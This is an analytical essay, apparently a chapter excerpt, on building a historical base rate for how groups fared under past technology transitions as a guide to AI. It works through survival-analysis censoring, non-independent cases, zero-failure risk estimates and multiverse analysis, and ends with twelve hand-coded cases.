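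The link between machines and the vote is weaker. In 1830 farm labourers across southern England smashed threshing machines in the Swing riots. Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth (2020) found that parishes with threshing machines had more riots. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) found that places close to the riots were more likely to elect reformers to Parliament in 1831. Parliament passed the Reform Act the following year. So machines may have helped bring about reform by provoking riots that frightened voters and landowners.

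But campaigners had been demanding a wider vote since the 1770s, the French had just overthrown a king, and the 1832 act gave the vote mainly to middle-class men. Competition between the parties contributed a good deal to the extensions of 1867 and 1884. The First World War contributed much to the 1918 extension, which gave the vote to all adult men and most women over thirty. Greece gave nearly all its men the vote in 1844 and France did so in 1848, when both were much less industrial than Britain. A compiler who credits the British vote to successful adaptation to steam has to explain how Greece widened the vote without steam. She could safely count the factory acts and treat the wider vote as a change that happened during the window, partly because of industry.

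Attributing outcomes to a technology gets harder as the window lengthens. Between 1770 and 1914 Britain also acquired vaccination, sewers, railways, an empire and cheap American wheat. Allen thinks capital accumulation mattered more for wages than the wheat did, but his model leaves out trade, so it can't be used to estimate how much the wheat affected wages.

### Where the clock starts

Most technologies have no single start date. *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021) reviews recent research and confirms that British productivity accelerated gradually, with no "take-off" to mark the beginning. For steam, a compiler could choose Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712, Watt's patent of 1769, or the period after 1830, when steam first began to affect national productivity. Kishtainy reports that Crafts explains this delay by the small share of the economy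 made up by the industries that used steam early on.

Electricity shows how much the choice of starting date can matter. The best-known account of the long delay before factories gained from electric motors is *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David. Motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and just over half in 1919, and manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s. Reaching half took 88 years counting from Michael Faraday's experiments of 1831, 52 from the practical dynamo of 1867, 37 from Edison's power station in 1882, and 23 from the Niagara Falls transmission line of 1896.

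How long computing took to raise productivity depends on when one starts counting. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American output per hour then grew by nearly 3 per cent a year from about 1995 to 2004, roughly double the earlier rate, before slowing again. That is a lag of 24 years from the microprocessor of 1971, but about 50 from the first electronic computers of the mid-1940s. Steam took about 60 years from Watt's patent and electricity nearly 40 from Edison's power station, so computing was faster than both by the first count but slower than electricity by the second. The first count is the usual evidence that lags are getting shorter, and Kishtainy expects AI's effects on productivity to arrive faster than those of earlier technologies if computing is a guide.

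These productivity lags can't be used to date the harm to people. Weavers suffered once power looms worked well, but clerks might lose their jobs years before a productivity gain appears in the national accounts.

### Where it stops

People usually judge past transitions by their results up to the present. This can skew the verdict, because most of those who write about them live in rich countries during fairly good times. In 1932, with unemployment above 20 per cent in Britain and America, a writer could have judged electrification and mass production much more harshly. In 1842, after a trade slump and a wave of strikes, many sensible people thought steam was a mistake.

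Ending the window at a high point makes any series look better, even one with no trend. Suppose a group's income moves up and down between 90 and 110. A window that starts in an average year and ends at a peak will show a gain of 10 per cent. Someone compiling the cases can avoid this by fixing the length of the window for every case before looking at the outcomes, and by averaging the last few years of each window instead of using only one.

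A fixed window helps with high points, but many recent technologies haven't existed long enough to fill it. We don't yet know, for example, how the people whose work the internet disrupted will be doing sixty years after it arrived.

### Counting cases that have not finished

Suppose a compiler has eight invented cases and wants to know how long groups take to regain the income they had before a transition. Four groups recovered, after 12, 20, 35 and 50 years. The other four had not recovered when her data ended, 8, 15, 30 and 60 years after their transitions began. If she drops those four, she will find that every group recovered, in about 29 years on average. If she counts them as failures, she will find that only half recovered. Both findings would be wrong, because we don't yet know whether a group that has waited 8 years will recover.

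Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. They call such cases censored and keep each one in the count for as long as they observed it. The standard method, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, multiplies together the chances of getting past each recovery date without recovering:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Here S(t) is the share of groups that have not yet recovered after t years. For each date up to t when at least one group recovers, d is the number of groups that recover and n is the number of unrecovered groups the researcher was still following just before that date.

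| Years since the start | Groups still waiting and under observation | Groups that recover | Share still waiting afterwards | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 = 86% | 14% |
| 20 | 5 | 1 | 86% × 4/5 = 69% | 31% |
| 35 | 3 | 1 | 69% × 2/3 = 46% | 54% |
| 50 | 2 | 1 | 46% × 1/2 = 23% | 77% |

The group that had waited only 8 years drops out before the first recovery, so it doesn't affect the result. The group that had waited 30 years is counted as still waiting at 12 and 20 years, and then drops out. An estimated 31 per cent of groups recover within 20 years and 77 per cent within 50. These estimates are very rough because there are only eight cases.

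The method assumes that unfinished cases would recover at the same rate as the others. That could easily be false here, because the unfinished cases are mostly recent. If people recover from recent technologies faster or more slowly than from old ones, the older cases are a poor guide to the rest of the curve, and AI could differ from them more than most technologies do.

A compiler must also distinguish unfinished cases from groups that can never recover. If the group observed for 30 years had died out in that year, treating it as censored would mean assuming that it was going to recover like the others. The compiler should instead keep it permanently among the groups that have not recovered, which lowers the estimated share that recovers within 50 years from 77 to 66 per cent.

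### Putting AI on the same clock

AI is the most unfinished case. In November 2026, *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) compared it with earlier technologies at the same age. Both researchers work for micro1, a company that recruits people to produce training data for AI laboratories, and Mark Esposito is also at Northeastern University. Their employer has an interest in people believing that AI creates paid work. They list contract work on training data among the new jobs that payroll statistics miss, though they call it small compared with total employment.

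They date each technology by three stages: a breakthrough, a first usable product and a mass standard. For computing, these are the microprocessor in 1971, the first mass-market personal computers in 1977 and the IBM PC in 1981. For AI, they choose the image-recognition program AlexNet in 2012, the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 and ChatGPT in November 2022. They count years from the first usable product. By the second quarter of 2026, about seven years after GPT-2, 45 per cent of employed American adults used generative AI in their jobs. The internet had reached 42 per cent after about six years, and computers only 25 per cent after seven.

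If we count from GPT-2 as the first usable AI product, AI has spread about as fast as the internet. But GPT-2 is an odd choice, since hardly anyone outside research used it. If we count from ChatGPT, AI reached 45 per cent in about three and a half years, while the internet had reached only 16 per cent two to three years after it opened to business. So the choice of starting point partly determines whether AI looks like a familiar technology or an unusually fast one.

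Esposito and Zhang mainly argue that established firms shed jobs early, while new firms add them over many years. They support this with American census records that sort employment by firm age. Firms founded in 1978 employed 2.55 million people that year. By 1998, firms founded in 1978 or later employed 45.7 million, or 42 per cent of all payroll workers, while employment at older firms had fallen by 5.7 million. Each year's new firms still had about 80 per cent of their original jobs after five years.

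These numbers are hard to interpret without a comparison, because new firms open and old ones close whether or not an economy has computers. Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that the contribution of new firms doesn't by itself identify an effect of technology, so they also compared 84 industries by how exposed their occupations were to automation patents in the 1980s. By 1982, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average had lost about 5 percentage points more employment at its older firms, as a share of its total 1978 employment, and had gained less than 1 point at newer ones. By 1998 the estimates were a loss of 9 points and a gain of 6. The early loss is fairly well established, but the 1998 estimates are so imprecise that neither is distinguishable from zero. If the pattern is real, someone judging the transition in 1982 would have seen the losses but almost none of the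 gains.

For AI, they looked at job flows in 72 industries from the end of 2022 to the first quarter of 2026. Industries whose workers are more exposed to language models had neither significantly larger job losses at existing workplaces nor more jobs at new ones. The estimated extra loss for one standard deviation more exposure was 1.1 points, with a standard error of 1.9.

Esposito and Zhang warn that this null result could mean either that AI has no effect on hired hours or that a gradual effect is still on its way. In their model, if AI's efficiency gain arrived all at once, hired hours would fall by 4.6 per cent immediately, which would have shown in the data. If the gain spread over seven years, hours would dip by only 0.23 per cent after about four years and recover by year seven. That dip would be too small to detect, so the data fit both explanations equally well. These percentages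 depend on their assumption that AI makes computing 50 per cent more efficient, so a larger gain could bring a larger dip.

They suggest looking for the difference inside occupations, and in the hiring of young people, before it shows up in the totals for whole industries. There is already some evidence of it. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in 2025 a relative fall of 16 per cent in the employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI. Revelio Labs, a company that tracks employment through workers' profiles, repeated their method and put the gap for the youngest workers at 20 per cent by August 2026. Payroll records are too coarse to detect a small effect, and they also exaggerate losses because they record some new work late. Founders and freelancers may work for years before anyone puts them on a payroll, and in the model a delay of one to three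 years makes the dip look between two and a half and four times as deep as it is.

### One working life or several generations

Whether to wait longer depends on what the verdict is for. On Allen's rates, the average real wage rose by 13 per cent over the working life of someone who started in 1790 and worked until 1840. For someone who worked from 1840 to 1890, it rose by 92 per cent. Both lived through the same transition, and a single verdict on 1770 to 1914 merges their experiences.

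About forty years, one working life, is the right window for judging whether the people who went through a transition ended up no worse off. It should also guide decisions about compensation, retraining and pensions, and about whether to slow a technology down, because help has to reach people while they are alive. Forty years also leaves less time than a longer window would for wars, medicine and other inventions to distort the comparison. But it is too short to tell a slow recovery from a permanent loss. In 1840, for example, nobody could have known that British wages were about to grow faster than output.

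A window of several generations, say 120 years, can show whether a society's institutions caught up, whether descendants got back what their ancestors lost, and whether some losses never ended. It is also long enough for new kinds of work to appear. Esposito and Zhang cite an estimate by David Autor and colleagues that about 60 per cent of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that had not existed in 1940. That is good evidence that economies create work in the long run, but not that a typesetter who lost his job in 1975 found any of it.

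A compiler could use both windows and report two base rates, but the rates would cover different technologies. In 2026, a forty-year window includes only transitions that began by 1986, so it covers the personal computer but not the commercial internet. A 120-year window includes only those that began by 1906, which also excludes the computer, lean production and biotechnology. A longer wait therefore leaves out more of the technologies that most resemble AI.

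## How many independent cases are there?

Suppose someone pairs each of the 24 technologies on the list with the country best known for it and finds that all of those countries adapted. (Leaving out nanotechnology, which is a forecast, hardly changes the numbers below.) Twenty-four successes would be strong evidence if the transitions had been independent, but many of them depended on one another.

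Some of the technologies depended on earlier ones. Electricity helped make the computer possible, and Bekar and colleagues point out that the computer made the Internet possible. A country that collapsed during electrification would probably not have built computers later, so the Internet reached only places where earlier transitions had gone reasonably well.

The transitions also overlap. Carlaw and Lipsey's *A General Theory of Sustained Growth with CoExisting GPTs* models an economy in which a new technology arrives every 35 years on average and takes 130 years to complete 90 per cent of its spread, so nearly four are spreading at any moment. They chose those settings to reproduce known growth rates, so the numbers aren't measurements, but real transitions overlapped too. Americans were much richer in 1960 than in 1920, and someone who credits the whole rise in income to each of electricity,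 the motor vehicle and mass production counts it three times.

Most scorers would pair nearly all of the 14 entries from the last 250 years with Britain, the United States or a close neighbour. If British courts, banks and Parliament helped the country cope with the railway, they probably helped it cope with electricity too. Fourteen good outcomes could then be evidence mainly about one set of institutions.

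Countries also copy each other's ways of adapting. Bismarck's government introduced compulsory sickness insurance for German workers in 1883. David Lloyd George went to Germany in 1908 to study the system, and Britain passed the National Insurance Act in 1911. Because Britain copied Germany, the two countries are not independent cases of a society learning to protect industrial workers.

### Galton's problem

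Anthropologists have argued about this difficulty since 1888, when Edward Tylor presented a study of marriage and descent customs in about 350 societies. He thought the customs developed in a regular sequence as societies became more complex. The statistician Francis Galton objected that some of the societies might have taken their customs from a common source, which would make them "duplicate copies of the same original". Anthropologists now call this Galton's problem.

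One remedy is to pick societies that have had little contact with one another. In *Standard Cross-Cultural Sample*, Murdock and White (1969) sorted more than 1,250 societies into about 200 provinces of peoples with similar languages and cultures, then took one well-described society from nearly every province, for a total of 186. They tied each society to a place and a date, such as the Māori in 1820. They usually chose the earliest date with good descriptions, because contact with Europeans had been making cultures more alike. They left out the Belgians, Dutch, English, French, Germans, Italians, Portuguese and Spaniards, arguing that the peoples these nations had colonised already reflected their cultures. The same rule would remove most of the European countries that the argument from past technologies relies on.

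Murdock and White then checked how well their remedy had worked. They arranged the 186 societies in a line running from neighbour to neighbour across the map, and compared pairs one step apart, two steps apart and so on, by language, economy, political organisation and rules of descent. Adjacent societies were far more alike than expected by chance, and the overall resemblance fell to the level of chance only at nine steps. A sample free of shared history would therefore contain at most about 20 societies, which they considered too few for reliable correlations.

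Related cases don't always inflate a correlation. In the full sample, the correlation between farming and government above the village level was 0.46. In a note added in 2002, White reported that it averaged 0.53 in subsamples of societies spaced further apart. He still advised researchers to reduce the sample size in their calculations whenever similar societies cluster, because duplicates make a correlation look more certain than it is, even when they don't change its size.

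### Accidental patterns on a map

Economic historians have had the same problem in studies of historical persistence, which relate conditions in a place to events there long before. Well-known examples link medieval pogroms in German towns to later support for the Nazis, and the slave trade to modern African incomes. These studies often report t statistics of four or five. A t statistic is an estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. By convention, a value above about 2 is "significant", meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it.

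Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, tested how often chance alone produces a strong correlation when neighbouring places resemble one another. He generated pairs of unrelated random patterns on a square map, giving nearby places similar values, and measured both patterns at 200 points. When the resemblance between places died out over about three-tenths of the map's width, nearly half of the pairs gave a t statistic above 2, and a quarter gave one above 3. When patterns vary this smoothly, the high and low areas of two unrelated patterns often coincide by chance.

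Kelly then compared the leading result from each of 27 published persistence studies with noise of this kind, and only about a quarter held up. *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly, 2024), a reworked version of the paper, applied a stricter method to 30 studies. Two results were significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and two more at 10 per cent. Conley and Kelly emphasise that the other effects may exist, and may even be large, but that the data can't show it.

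The mistake is also common in comparisons between whole countries. *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* (Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson, 2023) reviewed 100 highly cited articles. Only 42 per cent of those on economic development, and 8 per cent of those on cultural values, tried to allow for links between nations. When Claessens and his co-authors reran 12 published correlations with such an allowance, half were compatible with no relationship. Someone who noticed that countries with strong parliaments adapted better to steam could easily make the same mistake by counting each country as a separate case, because many of them are neighbours in north-west Europe.

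### What a clean record can show

Even if the cases were independent, a record without failures would leave room for a fair amount of risk, just as humanity's survival of past transitions does. Let p be the chance that a transition fails. The chance that n independent transitions all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would turn up only one time in twenty. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

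p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 24 cases the upper limit is 11.7 per cent. Surgeons use a shortcut for this calculation to estimate how common a complication might be when none of their patients has had it yet. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give the shortcut as 3/n and recommend it for more than 30 patients. For 24 transitions it gives 12.5 per cent, which is close enough, but for three it gives 100 per cent.

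The upper limit is the highest risk that fits the record reasonably well, so it is too pessimistic to be a best estimate. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to calculate a best estimate in the eighteenth century. Before looking at any cases, he treated every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, a starting assumption that statisticians call a prior.

His rule follows from a simple picture. Choose p as a random point on a line from 0 to 1, and let every transition be another random point on the line, which fails if it lands below p. The chance that n transitions all succeed is the chance that p is the lowest of n + 1 points, or 1/(n + 1). For the next transition to fail after those n successes, its point has to be the lowest of n + 2 and p the second lowest, which has a chance of 1/(n + 2) × 1/(n + 1). Dividing this by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance that the next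 transition fails, given that all n so far have succeeded:

1/(n + 2).

For 24 successes that is 1/26, or 3.8 per cent.

Treating all values of p as equally likely gives a different answer from treating all values of the log odds of failure, log(p/(1 − p)), as equally likely, though both sound neutral. In the 1940s, Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, proposed a prior that gives consistent results whichever scale is used. For events that either happen or don't, it is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which gives extra weight to values of p near 0 and 1. After n successes and no failures, the estimate of p becomes 0.5/(n + 1).

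| Independent cases, none of them failures | Laplace's estimate of p | Jeffreys' estimate of p | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 3.8% | 2.0% | 11.7% |
| 6 | 12.5% | 7.1% | 39.3% |
| 3 | 20.0% | 12.5% | 63.2% |

With 24 cases, the two priors give estimates less than two percentage points apart. With three cases the gap is 7.5 points, and the data cannot show which prior is right. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend building a prior from what is already known instead of searching for a neutral one. They also warn against using upper limits to be cautious, because this can backfire in later calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* explains that the pessimism grows when someone combines several such limits. A forecaster who adds up limits of 11.7 per cent for three separate dangers gets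 a total of about 35 per cent, although it is very unlikely that all three dangers are as great as their limits.

### Counting related cases

To adjust these figures for related cases, a researcher can estimate the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would carry as much information as the related ones she has. Suppose that the cases fall into clusters of m, and that any two cases in the same cluster have a correlation of r, where 0 means that their outcomes are unrelated and 1 means that they always match. If one case has a variance of v, the average of m independent cases has a variance of v/m. For m related cases, every pair adds a little shared variation, and the variance of the average becomes

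(v/m) × (1 + (m − 1)r).

The uncertainty is therefore what one would expect from a sample smaller by the factor in brackets, which medical researchers call the design effect. The effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

If 24 cases fall into four clusters of six, with a correlation of 0.6 within each cluster, the effective number of independent cases is 24 / (1 + 5 × 0.6) = 6. Using 6 cases instead of 24 raises Laplace's estimate of the risk from 3.8 to 12.5 per cent, and the upper limit from 11.7 to 39.3 per cent.

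The number of effective cases depends heavily on r, ranging from 24 if r is 0 to four, one for each cluster, if r is 1. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* found a median correlation of about 0.02 between patients of the same practice, which would leave 22 effective cases. Related countries resemble each other far more than that. Claessens and colleagues found that spatial proximity and shared ancestry often explain more than half of the variation between nations in development and values, so 0.6 is a reasonable guess for transitions, though nobody has measured it.

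A researcher can't estimate r from 24 successes and no failures, because a correlation describes how outcomes vary together and these outcomes don't vary. The value has to come from other data, as it did in the previous paragraph.

The formula is also only a rough guide because it needs clusters of equal size, as *Statistical Considerations for the Design and Analysis of Pragmatic Trials* points out. The technologies on the list don't divide so neatly. One could put the domestication of plants and animals in one cluster, the five ancient technologies from smelting to iron in another, the water wheel, the three-masted ship and printing in a third, and the 14 since the steam engine in a fourth. For unequal clusters, *The ThRombolysis in UnconTrolled Hypertension (TRUTH) protocol*, the plan for a stroke trial, uses a design effect of

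1 + r((cv² + 1)m − 1),

where m is the average cluster size and cv is the standard deviation of the sizes divided by that average. Here cv² is 0.625, the design effect is 6.25 and the effective sample size is 3.8, which is less than the number of clusters. It falls so low because a plain average lets the 14 industrial technologies dominate. At a correlation of 0.6, those 14 carry as much information as 1.6 independent cases, and the two domestications as much as 1.25. Giving each cluster a weight that matches its information brings the total back up to 5.7.

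The formula describes the uncertainty of an average, so putting its result into the equations for zero failures is only an approximation. Suppose that in each cluster of six there is a 60 per cent chance that a common cause decides all the outcomes together, and that otherwise they are decided separately. The correlation is still 0.6, but calculating the upper limit directly gives 29 per cent instead of 39. Other ways of producing the same correlation give other limits. The calculation also treats the four clusters as independent, although the industrial technologies depended heavily on farming, iron and writing.

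### Forecasting from two or three events

Some forecasters have tried to learn from even smaller samples. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson argued that the world economy has passed through three periods of steady growth. He estimated that output doubled about every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 909 years when they farmed, and every 6.3 years after industrialization. Growth became about 246 times faster at the first transition and 144 times faster at the second. If a third transition sped up growth by a similar factor, output would double every nine to sixteen days.

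Hanson conceded that this evidence "weakly suggests" such a change. The evidence is weak because he had only two speed-ups to learn from. If the logarithms of the speed-up ratios follow a bell curve, two observations give a 95 per cent range of about 0.5 to 68,000 for the next one. The economy's next doubling time could then be anything from twelve years to 50 minutes.

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, criticised a related forecast in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). Michael Kremer had argued in 1993 that growth speeds up in proportion to the size of the economy, a trend that would lead to infinite growth within decades if it continued. Garfinkel found the estimates for early periods so unreliable that they barely supported the trend, even though the data cover many dates over many thousands of years. He accepted that growth rose around the Industrial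 Revolution, but concluded that a single change fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration.

Garfinkel thinks there is only one well-documented acceleration, and one case isn't enough to calculate how often accelerations happen. He doesn't claim to have shown that growth will stay steady. His criticism removes one historical reason for expecting explosive growth, but it doesn't affect any reasons that come from AI itself.

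In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, asked when researchers would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. Researchers had been trying since 1956, so by the end of 2020 he had 64 years of failure and no successes to work with. From that record, Laplace's rule gives a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. But the same rule would have given a 50 per cent chance in the first year of research and 91 per cent within ten years, which Davidson thought far too high.

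Davidson replaced Laplace's starting value with a first-year chance of around 1 in 300, based on rough comparisons with other ambitious research projects, technologies that had transformed work, and the time taken to prove famous mathematical conjectures. The same 64 failures then give a 4 per cent chance by 2036, compared with 20 per cent under Laplace's starting value. When Davidson counted progress by researchers' effort and computing power instead of by years, his central estimate was 8 per cent, with a range of 1 to 18.

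Davidson admitted that each of his comparisons was weak. He deliberately left out evidence about AI systems and offered his estimate as a starting point for people to revise with that evidence. He was forecasting when a technology would arrive, not how societies would cope with it, but his method also applies to adaptation, because a forecaster with three or four effective cases gets much of her answer from the prior.

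### A wider class or a closer one

Widening the reference class adds cases, but the added cases will tend to be less like AI. Suppose that transitions like AI fail 30 per cent of the time, and that we have three independent examples. Our estimate of the failure rate will typically be off by √(0.3 × 0.7 / 3), or 26 percentage points. Now suppose that a wider class fails 10 per cent of the time and contains the equivalent of six independent cases. Its sampling error is only √(0.1 × 0.9 / 6), or 12 points, but its failure rate is also 20 points too low, so the combined error is √(12² + 20²), or about 23 points. The wider class gives a slightly better estimate even though its transitions are less like AI.

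If transitions like AI failed half the time, the estimate from the wider class would be off by about 42 percentage points and the estimate from the three close examples by about 29. The compiler can't tell whether this is the case, because she can calculate the sampling error from the data but not the error from including dissimilar cases. The calculated error therefore makes a wide class look more accurate than it is.

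Adding related cases helps less than their number suggests. At a correlation of 0.6 between cases, adding ten more industrial technologies to the existing 14 raises their information from the equivalent of 1.59 independent cases to 1.62, and no number of additions could raise it past 1.67. One case from an unconnected society would add a full independent case. People domesticated plants independently in south-west Asia, China, Mesoamerica, the Andes and New Guinea, so farming alone offers about five nearly independent cases. Unfortunately, the most independent cases are also the least like AI, while computers and the Internet are more like AI but closely related to each other.

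One compromise is to use the wide class as a prior for the narrow one, in the spirit of Winkler et al.'s advice. Suppose the wide class has no failures and is worth six independent cases, and one of three closer cases failed. With Laplace's prior, the three closer cases alone put the risk of failure at 40 per cent. Adding the six distant successes lowers it to 2 in 11, or 18 per cent. If the compiler thinks the distant cases are so unlike AI that they should count as only two, the estimate is 2 in 7, or 29 per cent. Either way, she must leave the three closer cases out of the wide class to avoid counting them twice.

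## What base rate results when such a class is built step by step?

A compiler has to settle all of these questions for one set of cases, and the order matters. If she already knows that the hand-loom weavers fared badly, she can leave them out, count from an earlier date or choose a measure that makes their outcome look better, perhaps without noticing. The procedure below therefore settles the most easily biased decisions before she looks at the evidence.

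1. She writes down which technologies count before looking up how anyone fared. In the example below, the rule admits any technology that greatly changed how a society fed itself, worked, traded or fought, however narrow its use, so muskets and power looms count alongside electricity.
2. She lists the groups each technology affected by their position when it arrived. To the adopters, displaced workers, foreign competitors and conquered peoples she adds a fifth position, the customers who bought what it made. Without them, nearly every position after the first is one where losses are likely.
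3. She states a measure, a baseline and one or more windows, and uses the same ones for every group.
4. She looks up the outcomes and codes each one as yes, no, doubtful or missing. Blanks stay blank, and she leaves out cases whose window is still open.
5. She works out the result twice, first counting every doubtful case as a failure and then counting every one as a success.
6. She puts related cases into clusters and checks whether the answer changes when each cluster counts once.

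Psychologists protect the early steps by preregistration, publishing a plan before seeing the results. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide for researchers in many disciplines, recommends registering every option a researcher considers reasonable, with the reasons for rejecting others. This works less well for history, because anyone compiling such a list already knows what happened to the people of Hispaniola. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) warns that a researcher can still bias the set of options by adding some or leaving some out, and proposes collecting them from many people instead. Someone compiling a list of technology transitions could still ask a historian of India, a labour historian and a historian of the Pacific to list the affected groups separately. Each would probably name some that the others had forgotten.

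### Reporting every defensible answer

Even someone who compiles the class carefully will end up with several reasonable results. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, proposed reporting all of them. Their example was a finding by Durante, Rae and Griskevicius that, at the fertile point of their monthly cycle, single women are less religious and women in relationships are more religious. To test this, the original researchers had to decide which days counted as fertile, how to estimate where each woman was in her cycle, who counted as single, and whom to leave out.

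Steegen and colleagues listed the alternatives that other researchers, or the same researchers in other papers, had used. In the first of the two studies, the options gave 180 combinations, or 120 after they removed the contradictory ones. The published result had looked solid, but when they ran the analysis on all 120, only seven produced a statistically significant result. In the second study, 88 of 210 did, and much depended on whether a woman who described herself as "dating or involved with only one partner" counted as single. They call this a multiverse analysis, and its main use is to show which decisions the answer depends on.

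The specification curve is a way to display and test such results. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) arranges the results from lowest to highest in a chart and marks under each one the decisions that produced it. The paper applies the method to a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously. Across 1,728 reasonable ways to analyse the storms, the estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from one fewer death to 12 more. Most estimates were in the claimed direction, but only 37 were statistically significant.

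The last step is to shuffle the names among the storms many times, repeat all 1,728 analyses each time, and see how often chance alone produces an equally strong set of results. This step has no equivalent for a base rate, which describes how many groups adapted and involves no hypothesis of "no effect" to test.

Simonsohn and his co-authors accept only analyses that fit the theory, are statistically sound and don't duplicate one another. Competent people will disagree about which ones qualify. The curve helps to separate that disagreement from cases where researchers accept the same analyses but each reports a different favourite. An optimist who counts nations and a pessimist who counts occupations disagree about which analyses are sound, whereas historians who code the same group differently accept the same analyses and report different ones.

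Short and colleagues add a useful restriction from Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad, that researchers shouldn't treat measures of different things as interchangeable. In an experiment where people have to detect a faint signal, for example, a researcher can record the share of right answers or use a score that corrects for some people's habit of saying yes. Both are respectable, but they measure different abilities. Short and colleagues think the same principles apply to sorting qualitative evidence into categories, which is what a compiler of transitions does. She can pool two codings of the same doubtful case, but she should report results for nations and for all groups separately, because those are answers to different questions.

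### Twelve cases

The codes below are original to this example. They come from no published dataset, and a specialist might well change several of them.

A group survived if, after 100 years, it still existed as a distinct people, workforce or trade with at least a quarter of its starting numbers. Living standards are measured by the real pay of a typical member, or the nearest substitute, compared with the level just before the technology reached the group. A people that has died out fails every later measurement, but a trade that has died out can still pass on living standards, since its members could find other work.

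| Technology and group | Start | Survived 100 years? | Living standards after 30 years | Living standards after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, early European farmers | Local arrival of farming | Yes, numbers grew | Missing | Missing |
| Farming, European hunter-gatherers | Local arrival of farming | Doubtful: lived beside farmers for centuries in some regions, almost vanished in others | Missing | Missing |
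| Irrigation, southern Mesopotamia | Before 5000 BC | Yes | Missing | Missing |
| Ship, Spain | 1492 | Yes | Doubtful: output per head probably rose, but wages lagged behind prices | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| Ship, Taíno of Hispaniola | 1492 | No, a few hundred left by about 1550 | No: forced labour and mass death | No: hardly anyone left |
| Muskets, Māori | 1818 | Yes, about half their former number | Doubtful: trade boomed in the 1840s, but about one in five had died | Doubtful: more goods, but most of the land gone |
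| Mechanised textiles, British workers | 1770 | Yes | Yes, pay up about 12% | Yes, pay up about 70% |
| Mechanised textiles, British hand-loom weavers | 1770 | No, under 10,000 left | Doubtful: depends on the start date | No, a third of a labourer's pay or less by 1850 |
| Mechanised textiles, Indian producers | About 1810 | Doubtful: many weavers carried on, hand spinners did not | No: British goods were taking their markets | Doubtful: weavers' output growing again, spinners' work gone |
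| Electrification, US workers | 1882 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automatic switching, US telephone operators | 1920 | No, a few thousand left | Missing; worse off after ten years | Missing |
| Computing, US workers | 1971 | Unfinished | Doubtful: hourly pay no higher, pay with benefits higher | Unfinished |

The three oldest cases have blanks because archaeologists can rarely date a house or a grave to within 30 years. The survival column makes these cases look better than the full record does. Southern Mesopotamia passes because people were still irrigating their fields a century after they began, and any damage from salt came thousands of years later. The hunter-gatherers could pass too, although they disappeared as separate peoples nearly everywhere in Europe. Lengthening the survival window to 3,000 years would leave every case since 1492 unfinished.

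The 30-year code for the hand-loom weavers is doubtful because it depends on the start date. Counting from the first spinning machines in 1770 puts the reading in 1800, during the trade's golden age. But a compiler might prefer to start with the power loom, the machine that replaced the weavers. Edmund Cartwright built one in the mid-1780s but never made it profitable, despite spending about £30,000 on improvements. Counting from his loom puts the reading at about 1815, near the end of the good years. Counting from William Horrocks's loom, the first to succeed commercially, puts it in the early 1830s, after weavers' wages had collapsed. The code is yes for the first two start dates and no for the last.

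British workers as a whole are a firmer yes, because the test is only whether pay was lower than before. If the clock started in 1800, pay would be measured in about 1830. Average pay stayed flat over that period, so the case passes, even though *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* describes conditions in Manchester in the 1830s as appalling and dates more widely shared prosperity to after about 1850.

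The Māori code turns on whether the dead count. Survivors of the wars were growing wheat for Auckland and shipping it in their own vessels by the late 1840s, so if the compiler looks only at people who were alive in 1848, she could reasonably code a yes. If she includes those whom the wars killed or enslaved, she would probably code a no. (The code for 1918 is doubtful partly because settlers and the Crown took most of the land, and muskets had little to do with that.)

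The 30-year entry for the telephone operators is blank because the evidence follows them for only ten years. Many were worse off by then, and Feigenbaum and Gross found that the older ones were also more likely to have moved away, but some of these women might have recovered during the boom of the 1940s. The complete records of the 1950 census were not yet available to Feigenbaum and Gross. Someone could fill the blank by tracing the operators of 1920 in those records.

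### What the codes add up to

The next table treats Spain, British workers and the two groups of American workers as the nations. Each range starts at the result when every doubtful case counts as a failure and ends at the result when they all count as successes.

| Rule set | Yes | Doubtful | No | Missing or unfinished | Share that adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nations only, living standards after 30 years | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 50–100% |
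| Nations only, living standards after 100 years | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 67–100% |
| Nations only, survival | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| All groups, living standards after 30 years | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 25–75% |
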